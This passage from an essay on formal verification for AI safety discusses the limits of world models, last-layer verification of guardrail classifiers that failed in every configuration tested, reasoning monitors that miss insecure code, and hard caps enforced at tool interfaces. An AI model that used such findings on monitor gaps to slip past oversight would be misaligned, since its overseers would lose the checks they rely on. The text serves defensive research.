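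Defenders reply that the past is a poor guide because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and stronger attackers will make ordinary testing less adequate. The first reason has become stronger since 2024, as AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results. However, making proofs easier to produce does not supply a specification, and if AI helped build world models, people would still have to check that those models are right.

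A more cautious world model also makes safety harder to prove. Allowing for sensor error was enough to make the HorizontalCAS safety proof fail, even though that system involves only two aircraft. A cautious model of what readers might do with a chatbot's answers would have to allow for misuse of almost any useful answer. The case for guarantees is therefore much stronger where engineers can specify the relevant part of the world than for open-ended conversation.

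### Monitors and tool interfaces

A guarantee for a small component may be more realistic than one for the whole model. Kezins and colleagues studied guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts or responses for harmful content. In the classifiers they trained, a transformer turns the text into a vector, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a sigmoid. They verified only this last layer. They drew boxes around the vectors of known harmful prompts and checked whether the layer labels every point in a box as harmful. The check is exact and fast because the signs of the weights determine which corner of a box has the lowest score.

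Every configuration they tested failed, including those for a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B that was 98.5% accurate on 200 test prompts. For the single boxes, running the classifier was enough to find the failure, without a verifier. Each box encloses all 10,000 harmful prompts used to build it, and each classifier scored some of those prompts far below its threshold. Verifying the last layer also leaves out the transformer, which is harder to verify because changing one token can move its output vector a long way.

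Some monitors read a model's written reasoning instead of its output. Wadhwa and colleagues found that such monitors can miss violations. They tested two models on programming tasks and selected the reasoning chains whose draft code passed a security check. For 22% of these chains from one model and 49% from the other, BEAVER certified that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the check.

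Tool interfaces are a better target for verification because a tool call can have a fixed format with few fields. Agarwal and colleagues argue that exhaustive verification in general is practical only when the inputs have a compact symbolic description. Suppose a customer service model can issue refunds only through a tool, and a short program rejects any refund above $200 and every refund after the tenth each day. The model then cannot refund more than $2,000 a day, whatever the prompt contains. Engineers can prove this from the program alone. The proof assumes that the model has no other way to move money, and it does not ensure that refunds go to the right customers.

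A small neural network could make finer decisions about refunds using only a few numbers, such as the amount, the age of the account and the number of recent refunds. Engineers could then use the methods for small networks to check it over its whole domain, for instance to prove that raising the amount never makes a refund look less suspicious. If the network also read the customer's message, the proof would again need a specification of meaning.
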